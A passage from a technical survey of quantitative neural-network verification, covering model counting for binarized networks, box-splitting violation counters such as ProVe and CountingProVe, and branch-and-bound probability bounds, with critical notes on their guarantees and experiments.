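which simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge -0.87$. If we write each input as a bit, with $x_i = 2b_i - 1$, the condition becomes $b_1 + b_2 + b_3 \ge 1.065$. The left side is a whole number, so the unit turns on exactly when at least two of the three bits are 1. Every unit in a binarized network reduces in this way to a cardinality constraint, a condition of the form "at least $c$ of these $n$ bits are 1". A negative weight just flips the bit.

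The example network has four more hidden units, each of which turns on if at least one input bit is 1. The output is 1 if all five hidden units are on, so it is 1 exactly when at least two input bits are 1. (The truth table in the paper has a slip for the input 110, which doesn't affect what follows.)

Suppose an attacker wants inputs with $b_3 = 1$ to produce the output 0. In the original network, only one of the four such inputs (001) does so. If the attacker cuts the connection from $b_2$ to the first hidden unit, that unit needs both $b_1$ and $b_3$ to be 1, and two of the four inputs (001 and 011) now produce 0. A conventional verifier finds such an input in both networks, while counting shows that the attack has doubled the number of these inputs.

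SAT solvers, which search for solutions to logical formulas, usually need clauses rather than cardinality constraints. NPAQ converts the constraints to clauses with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of small comparators that moves all the 1s to the front. After sorting, the $c$-th bit is 1 exactly when at least $c$ of the bits are 1. Most of this encoding resembles an earlier one by Nina Narodytska and colleagues in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, the first exact translation of a deep network into a Boolean formula.

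The formula grows only in proportion to the network, but it is still large. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, ran NPAQ on a network with 100 inputs and 150 hidden units and got a formula with about 908,000 variables and 1.6 million clauses.

### Keeping the number of solutions the same

Most of those variables describe the inside of the sorting networks. They don't affect the answer to a yes/no question as long as the formula has a solution exactly when the original constraint has one, but that condition doesn't guarantee a correct count of solutions.

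Take the constraint that $b_1$ and $b_3$ are both 1, which has one solution. Its sorting network is a single comparator with two outputs, $y_1$ for "at least one input is 1" and $y_2$ for "both are 1". An economical encoding uses three clauses,

$$y_2 \Rightarrow b_1, \qquad y_2 \Rightarrow b_3, \qquad y_1 \Rightarrow (b_1 \lor b_3),$$

and requires $y_2 = 1$. This forces both input bits to be 1. But $y_1$ can be either 0 or 1, because the third clause only limits when it may be 1. The formula therefore has two solutions where the constraint has one. (The paper prints the arrows the other way round, but its table of solutions matches the clauses above.)

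With ten such free variables, a single input would count 1,024 times. Dividing the total would not fix this, because different inputs can leave different numbers of variables free.

NPAQ instead counts the distinct settings of the original variables and ignores the rest. Baluta and colleagues call an encoding equicardinal if it meets two conditions:

- Every solution of the original constraint extends to at least one solution of the formula.
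- Every solution of the formula, restricted to the original variables, solves the original constraint.

Together these guarantee that the count over the original variables is correct. Baluta and colleagues also prove that joining two equicardinal encodings with "and" gives another equicardinal encoding, provided the two share only original variables. NPAQ can therefore encode each unit and the property separately, then join the encodings.

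### Estimating the count by random hashing

Listing the solutions one by one is hopeless when there are $2^{60}$ of them. NPAQ passes the formula to ApproxMC, an approximate model counter, which divides the solutions into random cells of roughly equal size, counts one cell and scales up:

1. Choose a random subset of the input bits, including each with probability one half, and require the number of 1s in it to be odd or even, as decided by a coin toss. On average, half the solutions meet this parity constraint.
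2. Add more parity constraints until few enough solutions remain to list.
3. Use a SAT solver to find the remaining solutions one at a time, excluding each one found, until the solver proves that there are no more.
4. If $n$ solutions remain after $m$ parity constraints, estimate the total as $n \cdot 2^m$.
5. Repeat with fresh parity constraints and take the median of the estimates.

For example, 14 parity constraints divide a million solutions into 16,384 cells, with an average of about 61 solutions each. If the solver finds 58 solutions in one cell, the estimate is 58 × 16,384, or about 950,000.

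One cell is enough because any two solutions fall into it independently. The variance of the number of solutions in the cell is therefore at most the mean, so with a mean of 61, the standard deviation is at most 7.8, or 13% of the mean. Larger cells give a smaller relative error, and more repetitions raise the confidence.

This gives the relative-error guarantee defined earlier, a factor of $1+\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random parity constraints. NPAQ's answer is therefore a randomized approximation, like a sampling estimate, even though NPAQ works from the weights and uses a logic solver. The guarantee is loose at the default settings of $\epsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, where an estimated rate of 10% means that the true rate is between 5.6% and 18%, with 80% confidence.

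Unlike sampling, NPAQ gives a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the rate falls. If only five of $2^{96}$ inputs have the property, the solver can list all five without any parity constraints, and the count is exact. If no input has the property, the solver proves that. However, a single solver call can take exponential time, and the theorem doesn't bound NPAQ's running time.

### Why counting is #P-hard even here

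To prove #P-hardness, Baluta and colleagues build a binarized network from an arbitrary list of clauses, with one hidden unit for each clause. For the clause $b_1 \lor \lnot b_2 \lor b_3$, the unit turns on if

$$x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + 2 \ge 0,$$

with inputs of +1 for true and −1 for false. If all three parts of the clause are false, the left side is −1. Each true part adds 2, so one is enough to turn the unit on. The output unit then turns on only if every clause unit is on. An input produces the output 1 exactly when it satisfies all the clauses, so a fast exact counter for binarized networks would also count the solutions of any such formula.

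(The printed proof adds 3 instead of 2, which would turn the unit on even when the clause is false. Also, in a network where every unit connects to every input, a clause unit needs a way to ignore irrelevant variables. One solution is to give each variable two copies that the property requires to be equal, so that weights of +1 and −1 cancel.)

Because the construction preserves the count, the earlier limit on polynomial-time estimates with relative error also holds for binarized networks. This limit applies to all sampling methods, including splitting, however they choose their inputs. NPAQ can give estimates with relative error for every network only because it sets no limit on running time.

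### What the experiments measured

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 binarized networks with 4,692 to 53,010 parameters and up to three hidden layers. Some classify MNIST digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. The others use 66 yes/no features from US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Encoding a network took at most a minute. NPAQ solved 1,025 of the 1,056 resulting formulas (97.1%) with a limit of 24 hours and one processor core per formula. Of the 31 failures, 27 came from the largest network design.

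To measure robustness, NPAQ counted how many versions of each of 30 test images with a few pixels flipped were adversarial. The table shows the adversarial share, averaged over the 30 images. The first column allows up to two flips, and the others require exactly three, four or five.

| Hidden units per layer | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips | Timeouts in 120 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
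| 100 | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% | 22 |

The averages leave out the images on which NPAQ timed out, and the 38.7% is based on only 13 of the 30 images. Baluta and colleagues conclude that the first network has the fewest adversarial inputs and the last has the most, but this is true only at five flips. At every smaller distance, the third network has the fewest and the second has the most.

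They also retrained the networks on adversarial examples, using two versions of this defence, and again counted the adversarial inputs within two flips. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the defended network had more of them than the original.

Greater precision takes much more time. On three formulas from the census networks, reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.8 to 0.1 increased the time from under 21 minutes to between 3 and 9 hours. When Baluta and colleagues also lowered $\delta$ to 0.01, two of the formulas took about 15 hours and the third timed out. The estimates changed by only about 10%, which suggests that NPAQ is usually far more accurate than its default guarantee.

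The census results are another sign of this. For each network and each sensitive feature, such as gender, NPAQ separately estimated how often changing the feature raised the predicted income class, lowered it or left it the same. The three shares should add up to 100%, and in all twelve cases they total between 98% and 104%.

### The case against random sampling

Baluta and colleagues reject random sampling because rare events need too many samples. They are right about rare events, but the average densities in their robustness table are between 10% and 39%. At a true rate of 10%, 100 random samples give an estimate within a factor of 1.8 about 94% of the time, which is better than NPAQ's default guarantee. If 300 of 3,000 samples change the output, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 9% to 11%.

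These perturbation sets are small enough to check completely, which would give an exact result. There are only 5,051 ways to flip up to two of 100 pixels and about 75 million ways to flip exactly five, though Baluta and colleagues describe such sets as too large to go through one by one. Running their largest network on all 75 million images takes about four trillion additions and subtractions, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds.

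Some images have much lower densities than the average. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, found that 125 of the 960 robustness formulas have no solution. A logic solver can prove that there are no adversarial inputs in these cases, but so could checking every input in the set.

The other two applications involve sets too large to check completely, and some of the rates are lower. One concerns trojan attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to assign any image with a certain small pattern to a chosen class. NPAQ estimated how often the attack succeeds across all $2^{96}$ images with the pattern, and its estimates range from 0.15% to 70%. Even at 0.15%, 7,000 random samples would contain about ten successes, enough to match NPAQ's default guarantee.

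The trojan counts also depend heavily on the uniform distribution. One network assigned 77.7% of test images containing the pattern to the attacker's class, but only 0.19% of all possible images containing it. Nearly all of those possible images look like random noise, so the low figure doesn't mean the attack fails on pictures of digits.

The smallest nonzero rate in the census results is 2.07%. One entry is 0.00%, the rate at which changing "married" to "divorced" raises one network's predicted income class. With up to $2^{66}$ possible inputs, a rate that rounds to 0.00% could mean no cases or more than a quadrillion. NPAQ can distinguish between these possibilities and sampling can't, but the published table doesn't show which is true. The argument for using NPAQ on rare events is sound in theory, but these experiments do little to test it.

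### Exact counts from decision diagrams

For small perturbations, decision diagrams can give an exact count without randomness. A binary decision diagram is a branching chart that checks the input bits in a fixed order and merges branches when the difference between them no longer affects the result. For "at least two of three bits are 1", it needs only four nodes, because only the number of 1s so far matters at each point.

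Counting works backwards through the diagram. Three of the four settings of the other two bits satisfy the constraint if the first bit is 1, and one does if it is 0. The total is therefore four. A diagram for "at least 50 of 100 bits are 1" needs 2,550 nodes to represent more than $10^{29}$ solutions.

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds such diagrams for whole binarized networks. It starts with a diagram of the perturbation set and adds one layer at a time. At each layer it covers only the hidden-unit patterns that some input in the set can produce, which keeps the diagrams from growing too fast. The final diagrams, one for each class, give exact counts and show which classes the adversarial inputs fall into.

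The 2023 paper introduces a faster version that uses several processor cores and compares it with NPAQ on four networks and 30 images. The new tool solved all 360 cases, while NPAQ reached the eight-hour time limit on 66. The table gives average times for up to four flipped pixels on the three networks with 100 inputs, excluding two cases that NPAQ failed to solve.

| Hidden units per layer | NPAQ | Decision diagrams, sequential | Decision diagrams, 39 parallel workers |
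|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,090 s | 707 s | 38 s |
| 50, 20 | 2,102 s | 68 s | 4 s |
| 100, 50 | 5,197 s | 1,285 s | 44 s |

The fourth network has 784 inputs, and adversarial inputs are rarer there, making up about 1.2% of the set at two flips in the cases NPAQ solved. This is closer to the situation Baluta and colleagues designed NPAQ for, but NPAQ timed out on 14 of the 30 images at two flips, 23 at three and 27 at four. The timeouts are probably due to the size of the formula, which has almost six million variables, rather than the low rate.

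All 294 of NPAQ's estimates were within 20% of the exact counts, far inside the guaranteed factor of 1.8. The 2021 paper had reported that 26 of 115 estimates broke the guarantee, but it defined an adversarial input as one whose prediction differs from the image's true label, whereas NPAQ compares the prediction with the network's own prediction for the original image. The two counts differ whenever the network misclassifies the original, so the earlier result is not evidence against NPAQ.

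On some networks, decision diagrams are no faster than checking every input. In the 2021 paper, the average time for a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units rose from 0.65 seconds at two flips to 17,399 seconds at five. These times work out to roughly 5,000 to 8,000 images per second, far fewer than an ordinary processor can check by running a network this small directly.

The results are much better for a network with 784 inputs and four narrow hidden layers of 30 to 50 units. Zhang and colleagues took an average of four minutes to count the adversarial inputs among the more than 300 trillion images within six flips. The narrow first layer probably explains the difference, because many images produce the same pattern of hidden units and the diagram can group them.

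Large input sets are a harder limit for decision diagrams. For a network with 64 inputs and only 10 hidden units, even the 2023 version could not build a diagram of the full input space within eight hours. NPAQ handled sets of $2^{66}$ and $2^{96}$ inputs, so hashing remains useful when the input set is too large for a diagram. Neither approach extends easily to ordinary networks. *QVIP* (2022) notes that decision diagrams can hardly handle networks whose values have several bits instead of one, because there are too many possible values. For real-valued networks, the counting methods in the next section split the input space.

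### Faster counters and checkable answers

Yang and colleagues speed up hashing by removing the sorting networks. They build cardinality constraints into the SAT solver, which tracks how many of each unit's inputs are true and how many are undecided. For example, if a unit that needs at least 50 true inputs is on, and only 50 of its inputs are true or undecided, the solver sets the undecided ones to true.

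The new counter solved 868 of the 960 robustness formulas from Baluta and colleagues' experiments, using the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ but a limit of 5,000 seconds. ApproxMC on the clause encoding solved 770, and Ganak, an exact counter, solved 424. Determining only whether an adversarial input exists was much easier, and the solver did so for every formula in at most 75 seconds. The comparison does not include decision diagrams.

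The counter can also produce a certificate listing the solutions in each cell, and a separate program checks that the list is correct and complete. Yang and colleagues obtained certified counts for 827 of the 960 formulas. With the clause encoding, they obtained only 41, largely because its certificates have to record a value for every auxiliary variable. While developing the checker, they found a bug in their own solver that made it derive false conclusions about units that were off. The bug would have been hard to find through ordinary testing.

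A certified count is still an estimate. The certificate shows that the program calculated correctly for the parity constraints it drew, but at these settings there is a chance of up to 20% that an unlucky draw puts the estimate off by more than a factor of 1.8.

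## Counting violations by splitting the input space

For networks with real-valued weights, an algorithm can divide the input space into boxes until each box contains only violations or only safe inputs, then add up the sizes of the boxes that contain violations. Marzari and colleagues named this counting problem #DNN-Verification in 2023 and gave two algorithms for it, an exact one and a randomized one called CountingProVe. Later tools from the same group rely more on random samples and less on solvers.

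### Halving boxes until each is pure

The exact algorithm works with any complete verifier. It starts with the whole input region as a single box:

1. Ask the verifier whether the box contains a violation. If it doesn't, the box adds nothing to the count.
2. If it does, ask whether the box also contains a safe input. If it doesn't, add the whole box to the count.
3. If the box contains both, cut it in half and go back to step 1 with each half.

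Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a two-input network that should never produce a negative output. On a grid with 0.01 spacing, the exact algorithm counts 8,951 violations among the 10,201 points, a rate of 87.7%.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the boundary between violations and safe inputs. In the unit-square example, the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.8$ runs diagonally, so every box it cuts through contains both kinds of input, and the method keeps halving those boxes until they reach the resolution of the grid. A boundary that runs across the whole input space passes through roughly a thousand boxes of side 0.001 with two inputs, and roughly a trillion with five.

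The running times show this growth. On three networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, the exact count took 196 to 234 minutes. On networks with five or ten inputs, and on ACAS Xu, it did not finish within 24 hours. Even the two-input times are long, since running such a small network on all million points of a grid with spacing 0.001 takes about a second.

An earlier counter, ProVe, uses interval arithmetic instead of a solver. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli introduced ProVe and the term "violation rate" in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). ProVe computes lower and upper limits for every unit, layer by layer, from the limits of the input box. If the upper limit for "turn left" is below the lower limit for "turn right", the network doesn't select "turn left" for any input in that box.

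These limits are loose for large boxes because the calculation ignores that different units depend on the same inputs. In one small example, the limits on the output are 6 and 56, and halving the box narrows them to 8 and 54. ProVe therefore needs many more boxes than a solver-based counter, but a graphics card can process them in parallel. ProVe stops splitting at a chosen resolution, such as the precision of a robot's distance sensor.

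Corsi and colleagues used ProVe to compare six collision-avoidance networks. All six had reached the maximum reward in training, but their violation rates on two simple rules, such as "if an intruder is close on the left, never turn left", ranged from about 50% down to 5%. The estimated collision rate fell in the same order, from 14.2% to 0.7%.

They also describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of failure in use. Their evidence is a pole-balancing task in which the controller rarely encounters the violating inputs. The bound doesn't hold in general, because a controller that spends most of its time among violating inputs will have a probability of failure higher than the violation rate.

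### The #P-completeness proof

The hardness proof uses the 3-SAT construction from the first section. If every input is 0 or 1, the network's output reaches the number of clauses exactly when the input satisfies the formula. If we call that output a violation, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast way to count violations would therefore also count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula, which is a #P-complete problem. On a finite grid, #DNN-Verification also belongs to #P, since each violating grid point is a certificate that one run of the network can check.

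The inputs must be restricted to 0 and 1 because of the gap in the original construction that Sälzer and Lange repaired. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of each clause sum to 1.5, so the network treats every clause as satisfied, even when the formula has no solution. Marzari and colleagues suggest that a finer grid would remove the need for the restriction, but a finer grid would include the point where every input is 0.5. The theorem is still correct, because networks with 0/1 inputs are a special case of the problem.

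### CountingProVe: following one random path

CountingProVe explores a single random path through the tree of boxes instead of the whole tree:

1. Sample violations in the current box and find their median along one of the inputs.
2. Cut the box at the median, so that about half the violations lie on each side.
3. Toss a coin to choose which half to keep.
4. After $s$ cuts, count the violations in the remaining box exactly.
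5. Multiply this count by $2^{s-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a small safety margin, and divide by the number of points in the original region.
6. Repeat the procedure $t$ times and report the smallest result as a lower bound on the violation rate.

The bound is valid even if the cuts are very uneven. Any given violation survives each coin toss with probability one half, so it ends up in the last box with probability $2^{-s}$, wherever the cuts fall. Suppose $V$ of the $A$ points in the original region are violations, and $V_s$ of them are in the last box. Then $E[V_s] = V/2^s$, and the mean of the estimate is

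$$E\!\left[\frac{2^{s-\beta}\,V_s}{A}\right] = 2^{-\beta}\,\frac{V}{A} = 2^{-\beta}p.$$

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random variable is at least $c$ times its mean with probability at most $1/c$. With $c = 2^{\beta}$, a single estimate is therefore at least $p$ with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The smallest of $t$ independent estimates is too high only if all of them are, which has probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$.

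Marzari and colleagues use $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$ repetitions. The error probability can be as high as 98.6% with one repetition, but 350 repetitions reduce this bound to $2^{-7}$, or about 0.78%. A larger $\beta$ needs fewer repetitions but gives a wider interval. On a network with a true rate of 55.2%, their usual settings gave an interval from 54.1% to 57.5% in 34 minutes, while five repetitions with $\beta = 1.5$ gave 19.4% to 84.4% in 32 seconds.

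The parity constraints in ApproxMC also halve the solutions at random, but they spread neighbouring solutions over different cells, which limits the variance. CountingProVe keeps neighbouring violations together, so a badly placed cut can leave nearly all of them on one side. Its proof therefore uses only the mean and doesn't limit how far the lower bound can fall below the true rate.

For an upper bound, CountingProVe applies the same procedure to the safe inputs and subtracts the result from 100%. Marzari and colleagues state that both bounds hold together with the same probability as either one alone, and report at least 99% confidence for the interval. This confidence level doesn't follow, because either bound can fail without the other. The union bound adds the two failure probabilities to get 0.0156, which gives a confidence of 98.4%. Reaching 99% would take 383 repetitions instead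 of 350.

### ACAS Xu: exact counts, intervals and samples

On the five- and ten-input networks and on ACAS Xu, CountingProVe returned intervals between 2.3 and 4.8 percentage points wide, in two to five hours. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,000 random samples give an interval 3 percentage points wide with 99% confidence, and evaluating them takes a fraction of a second on networks of this size.

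CountingProVe uses far more samples than this. On ACAS Xu, it draws 3 million samples to find each median, makes 45 cuts per repetition and runs 350 repetitions. If every cut uses the full sample, a single bound requires about 47 billion runs of the network. The first cut of the first repetition samples the whole input region, so recording the share of violations in that sample would give a 99% interval less than 0.2 percentage points wide.

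The width of CountingProVe's interval also depends heavily on sampling. On one two-input network, increasing the sample for each median from 500,000 to 5 million narrowed the interval from 13.8 to 2.2 points. This is probably because the last box is so small that it usually lies entirely on one side of the boundary. The exact count is then trivial, and most of the error comes from where the cuts are placed.

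Two later papers make it possible to check the ACAS Xu intervals. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) combined ProVe with symbolic linear relaxation, which bounds each unit by two linear functions of the inputs instead of two numbers. This preserves some of the dependencies that interval arithmetic loses. The tighter bounds leave fewer boxes to split, and a graphics card checks a whole level of the tree at once. The resulting counter, ProVe_SLR, produced exact rates for three ACAS Xu networks.

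Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, ran a million random samples on 33 of the 34 ACAS Xu networks for which CountingProVe had returned intervals. Both papers use the standard property $\phi_2$, which requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the highest of the five scores when the intruder is distant and much slower. The table compares the three methods, each of which ran on a different computer.

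| ACAS Xu network | Exact count, ProVe_SLR | CountingProVe interval | One million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | 1.30% to 3.61% in 4 h 3 min | 1.44% in 0.5 s |
| 4.9 | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | 0.10% to 2.61% in 4 h 7 min | 0.15% in 0.5 s |
| 5.8 | 2.2% in 4 h 35 min | 1.96% to 4.65% in 4 h 1 min | 2.26% in 0.5 s |

Apart from one network with no violations, the sampled rates range from 0.15% to 2.8%, with a margin of error below 0.05 percentage points at 99% confidence. All 33 CountingProVe intervals contain the sampled rate, so the lack of a union bound caused no visible errors. But the sampled rate is always much closer to the lower bound because the upper bounds are loose.

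At these settings, the safety margin $\beta$ makes CountingProVe's estimate of the safe rate on average only 98.6% of the true safe rate, so even a network with no violations gets an upper bound of at least about 1.4%. Marzari and colleagues also tested ACAS Xu networks that completely satisfy another property, $\phi_3$. For each of the five networks whose results they list, CountingProVe took more than three and a half hours and returned an upper bound between 2.26% and 2.88%. About 210 random samples without a violation would give the lowest of these bounds with the same confidence.

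CountingProVe is not well suited to rare violations either. If sampling finds no violations, CountingProVe has to cut the box at random, and the half it keeps may contain none. It reports the smallest of the 350 results as its lower bound, so one repetition that ends in a box without violations reduces the bound to zero.

### Where exact counting helps

ProVe_SLR also handled robot-navigation networks with more inputs than ACAS Xu. For three networks with nine inputs, it found violation rates between 21% and 28%, taking three to four and a half hours each. For a network with 13 inputs, it found a rate of 22.1% in under six hours. These results do not show that the method works well in nine dimensions, because in the navigation property that Marzari and colleagues describe in detail, seven of the nine inputs vary over a range of 0.05 or less. That leaves the counter little to split except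 the heading and distance of the goal.

Their estimate understates how quickly the number of boxes grows with the number of inputs. They estimate that splitting each of five inputs 12 times gives $5 \cdot 2^{12}$ boxes, or about 20,000. But halving the region 12 times along each of five inputs can produce up to $2^{60}$ boxes, or about a quintillion.

Marzari and colleagues argue that sampling is too risky for safety-critical uses because it can miss rare violations. In their example, a million samples from a network with three inputs contained no violations, while ProVe_SLR found a rate of 0.00012%. This is a weak case against sampling because, at that rate, a million samples contain 1.2 violations on average and none about 30% of the time. The zero-change rule would have given a correct upper limit of 0.0003%, and ten million samples would probably have included about a dozen violations.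 The argument would be much stronger for a rate of one in a trillion, where an exact count might still be possible on a small network.

Exact counting also produces a list of the violating boxes, which a sampled rate does not provide. Corsi and colleagues use this list as a safety check during operation. Before a robot arm moves, a simple controller tests whether the current input lies in a violating box. When the violation rate was low, searching the list took less than the 0.01 seconds that the arm needs for one step. At a rate of about 12%, the search took 1.02 seconds, too long for the arm to move without pauses. Engineers can also use the stored boxes to decide which situations to add to the training data.

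### ε-ProVe: labelling boxes by sampling

ε-ProVe aims to produce such a list without a solver. It keeps the exact algorithm's tree of boxes but tests each box with $n$ random samples. If all the samples are safe, it labels the box safe, and if all are violations, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box, down to a minimum side length $\epsilon$.

Marzari and colleagues base the guarantee on a 1942 result by Samuel Wilks about tolerance limits, which here amounts to the zero-change rule. If less than a share $R$ of a box is safe, all $n$ samples come out safe with probability below $R^n$. The experiments use $R = 0.995$ and $n = 3500$, which makes this probability about $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ per box. The overall confidence of 99.9% then holds for up to about 40,000 boxes. (The theorem counts only the boxes that the program returns, but each box it tests is another chance for a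 false label, so the limit should apply to all of them.)

On the networks with two inputs, ε-ProVe finished in under half a second and found safe regions covering nearly all of the safe area that an exact count had taken more than three hours to identify. Marzari and colleagues then ran ProVe on each of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe for one network. Only two boxes contained violations, which made up less than 0.05% of each box, well below the guarantee's limit of 0.5%.

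On ACAS Xu, ε-ProVe took between 4 and 28 seconds per network with violations, and its safe regions covered at most about 3% less than the sampled safe rate. This gap can be large relative to the violation rates, which are also only a few percent. On network 2.1, ε-ProVe leaves 2.5% of the input region outside the safe boxes, more than three times the sampled violation rate of 0.75%. The allowed impurity of 0.5% per box is also larger than the violation rate of some of these networks.

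A second guarantee is about how much of the safe region the boxes cover. If the region consists of boxes at least $k\epsilon$ wide in every direction, with $k$ at least 3, ε-ProVe should recover at least a share $((k-2)/k)^d$ of it, where $d$ is the number of inputs. However, the theorem requires $R > 1 - \epsilon^d$. With $R = 0.995$ and the five inputs of ACAS Xu, $\epsilon$ would have to exceed 0.35, and the boxes that make up the region would have to be more than 1.04 wide, but the input space is only 1 wide.

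The coverage guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the ACAS Xu experiments, and the good coverage there is an empirical result. With five inputs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires $R$ to exceed 0.99999, which takes about 1.6 million samples per box for 10,000 boxes.

### RF-ProVe: fewer and larger boxes

ε-ProVe can produce thousands of small boxes, which are hard to interpret. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, find larger ones with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random selection of the data. Their tool, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network and trains shallow trees to predict the labels. Each final branch of a tree corresponds to a box, and RF-ProVe keeps the boxes whose training samples all have the desired output.

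Some of these boxes look pure only because they contain few training samples. RF-ProVe therefore tests each one with fresh samples and discards it if any of them has the wrong output. The number of samples is

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R},$$

which is about 1,380 for $\delta = 0.001$ and $R = 0.995$. The table shows the results on the hardest task, a controller that steers an aircraft back into formation. PREMAP is a deterministic method whose regions provably contain no errors.

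| Method | Regions | Share of the true region covered | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The fresh samples matter a great deal. Without them, RF-ProVe returned 308 boxes on this task, with an error of 3.4%.

The stated 99.9% confidence is too high for the whole collection because the formula applies $\delta$ to each box separately. With 136 boxes, the union bound allows a probability of up to 13.6% that at least one contains more than 0.5% errors. A joint guarantee for 1,024 boxes requires only doubling the samples per box, to about 2,760. RF-ProVe also skips the fresh test if a box already contains enough training samples, which weakens the guarantee because the tree chose the box using those same samples.

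### Back to plain sampling

The most recent tool in this line, RNN-ProVe, estimates the violation rate by plain sampling with Hoeffding's inequality. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) introduces it for recurrent networks, which store a summary of past observations in a hidden state. The tool estimates how often a robot would choose a dangerous action in a given situation, depending on what it has seen before. Most conceivable hidden states never occur in practice, so Marzari and Marchesini train a classifier to recognise the feasible ones and sample only from those.

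On a small navigation task, an exact method using the same classifier found a violation rate of 1.43% in 216 seconds. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42% in 0.03 seconds, while uniform sampling over all hidden states gave an estimate of 23.9%. On a task with a 16 × 16 grid, the exact method reached its 45-minute limit, and RNN-ProVe again took a fraction of a second.

However, the error bound for the larger task is doubtful because it adds the classifier's error rate directly to the sampling error. The classifier was wrong on 1.6% of its test cases but accepted only 13% of the sampled states. If the test cases resemble those samples, up to an eighth of the accepted states could be infeasible, which could change the violation rate by much more than the stated 2.6 points. For extremely rare violations, Marzari and Marchesini recommend checking every feasible state when there are few enough.

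## Branch and bound: proven upper and lower bounds on the probability

The exact counter ProVe_SLR took between four and twelve hours on each of three ACAS Xu networks and returned no result until it finished. Branch and bound also splits the input space, but it maintains proven lower and upper bounds on the violation rate from the start, so an analyst can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. Most such tools use linear bound propagation to bound the network's output over each region.

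### Linear bound propagation

For a given region of inputs, linear bound propagation finds two linear functions that enclose the network's output. In a ReLU network, only the ReLU units are not already linear. Suppose the value $h$ entering a unit lies between $l$ and $u$ throughout the region. If $l \ge 0$, the unit is always on and outputs $h$. If $u \le 0$, it is always off and outputs 0. Otherwise the unit is "unstable", and two straight lines enclose its output:

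$$\alpha h \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

CROWN, a widely used algorithm for this, works backwards from the output. It replaces each unstable unit with whichever line keeps the overall bound valid, until only the network's inputs remain in the formula.

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The first unit is always on. The second is unstable and lies between $\alpha x$ and $(x+1)/2$, so

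$$\frac{x+1}{2} \;\le\; y \;\le\; x + 1 - \alpha x.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this shows that $y$ stays between 0 and 1, its true range. Interval arithmetic would give −1 to 2 because it doesn't account for both units depending on $x$.

The bounding lines are much looser on large networks. Splitting a region tightens them because fewer units are unstable in a smaller region, and those that are still unstable have shorter input ranges.

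### Adding up the decided regions

The loop works as follows:

1. Start with the whole perturbation set as one region, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Take the most probable undecided region and bound the network's output on it.
3. If the output changes everywhere in the region, add the region's probability to the lower bound. If it changes nowhere, subtract that probability from the upper bound.
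4. Otherwise split the region and return the parts to the list.

The upper bound is therefore the total probability of every region not yet proven unchanged. On the unit square, where the output changes when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.8, halving each undecided box along both sides gives these bounds:

| Rounds of halving | Undecided boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
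| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.012 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.016 | 0.022 |

A few rounds are often enough to decide whether the rate is above or below a threshold. After three rounds, the loop has examined 13 boxes and proved that the rate is below 5%, even though it has not yet found a box where the output always changes. A fourth round proves that the rate is above 1%. But the loop would never settle whether the rate is at most 2%, because the true rate is exactly 2% and the bounds only approach it.

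From the third round on, each round roughly doubles the number of undecided boxes and halves the gap between the bounds. As in exact counting, the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of inputs $d$, because the boundary crosses about $(1/h)^{d-1}$ boxes of side $h$. The total volume of these boxes is roughly proportional to $h$, so narrowing the gap tenfold takes about ten times as many boxes with two inputs and 10,000 times as many with five. For a 784-pixel image, halving every pixel's range once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes.

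### PROVEN: one pass without splitting

Linear bounds can also give a probability without any splitting. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, bound the margin by which the correct class beats one other class. If the margin is at least $a \cdot x + d$ throughout the ball, the probability that the correct class wins is at least the probability that $a \cdot x + d$ is positive. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ around an image $x_0$, that probability is

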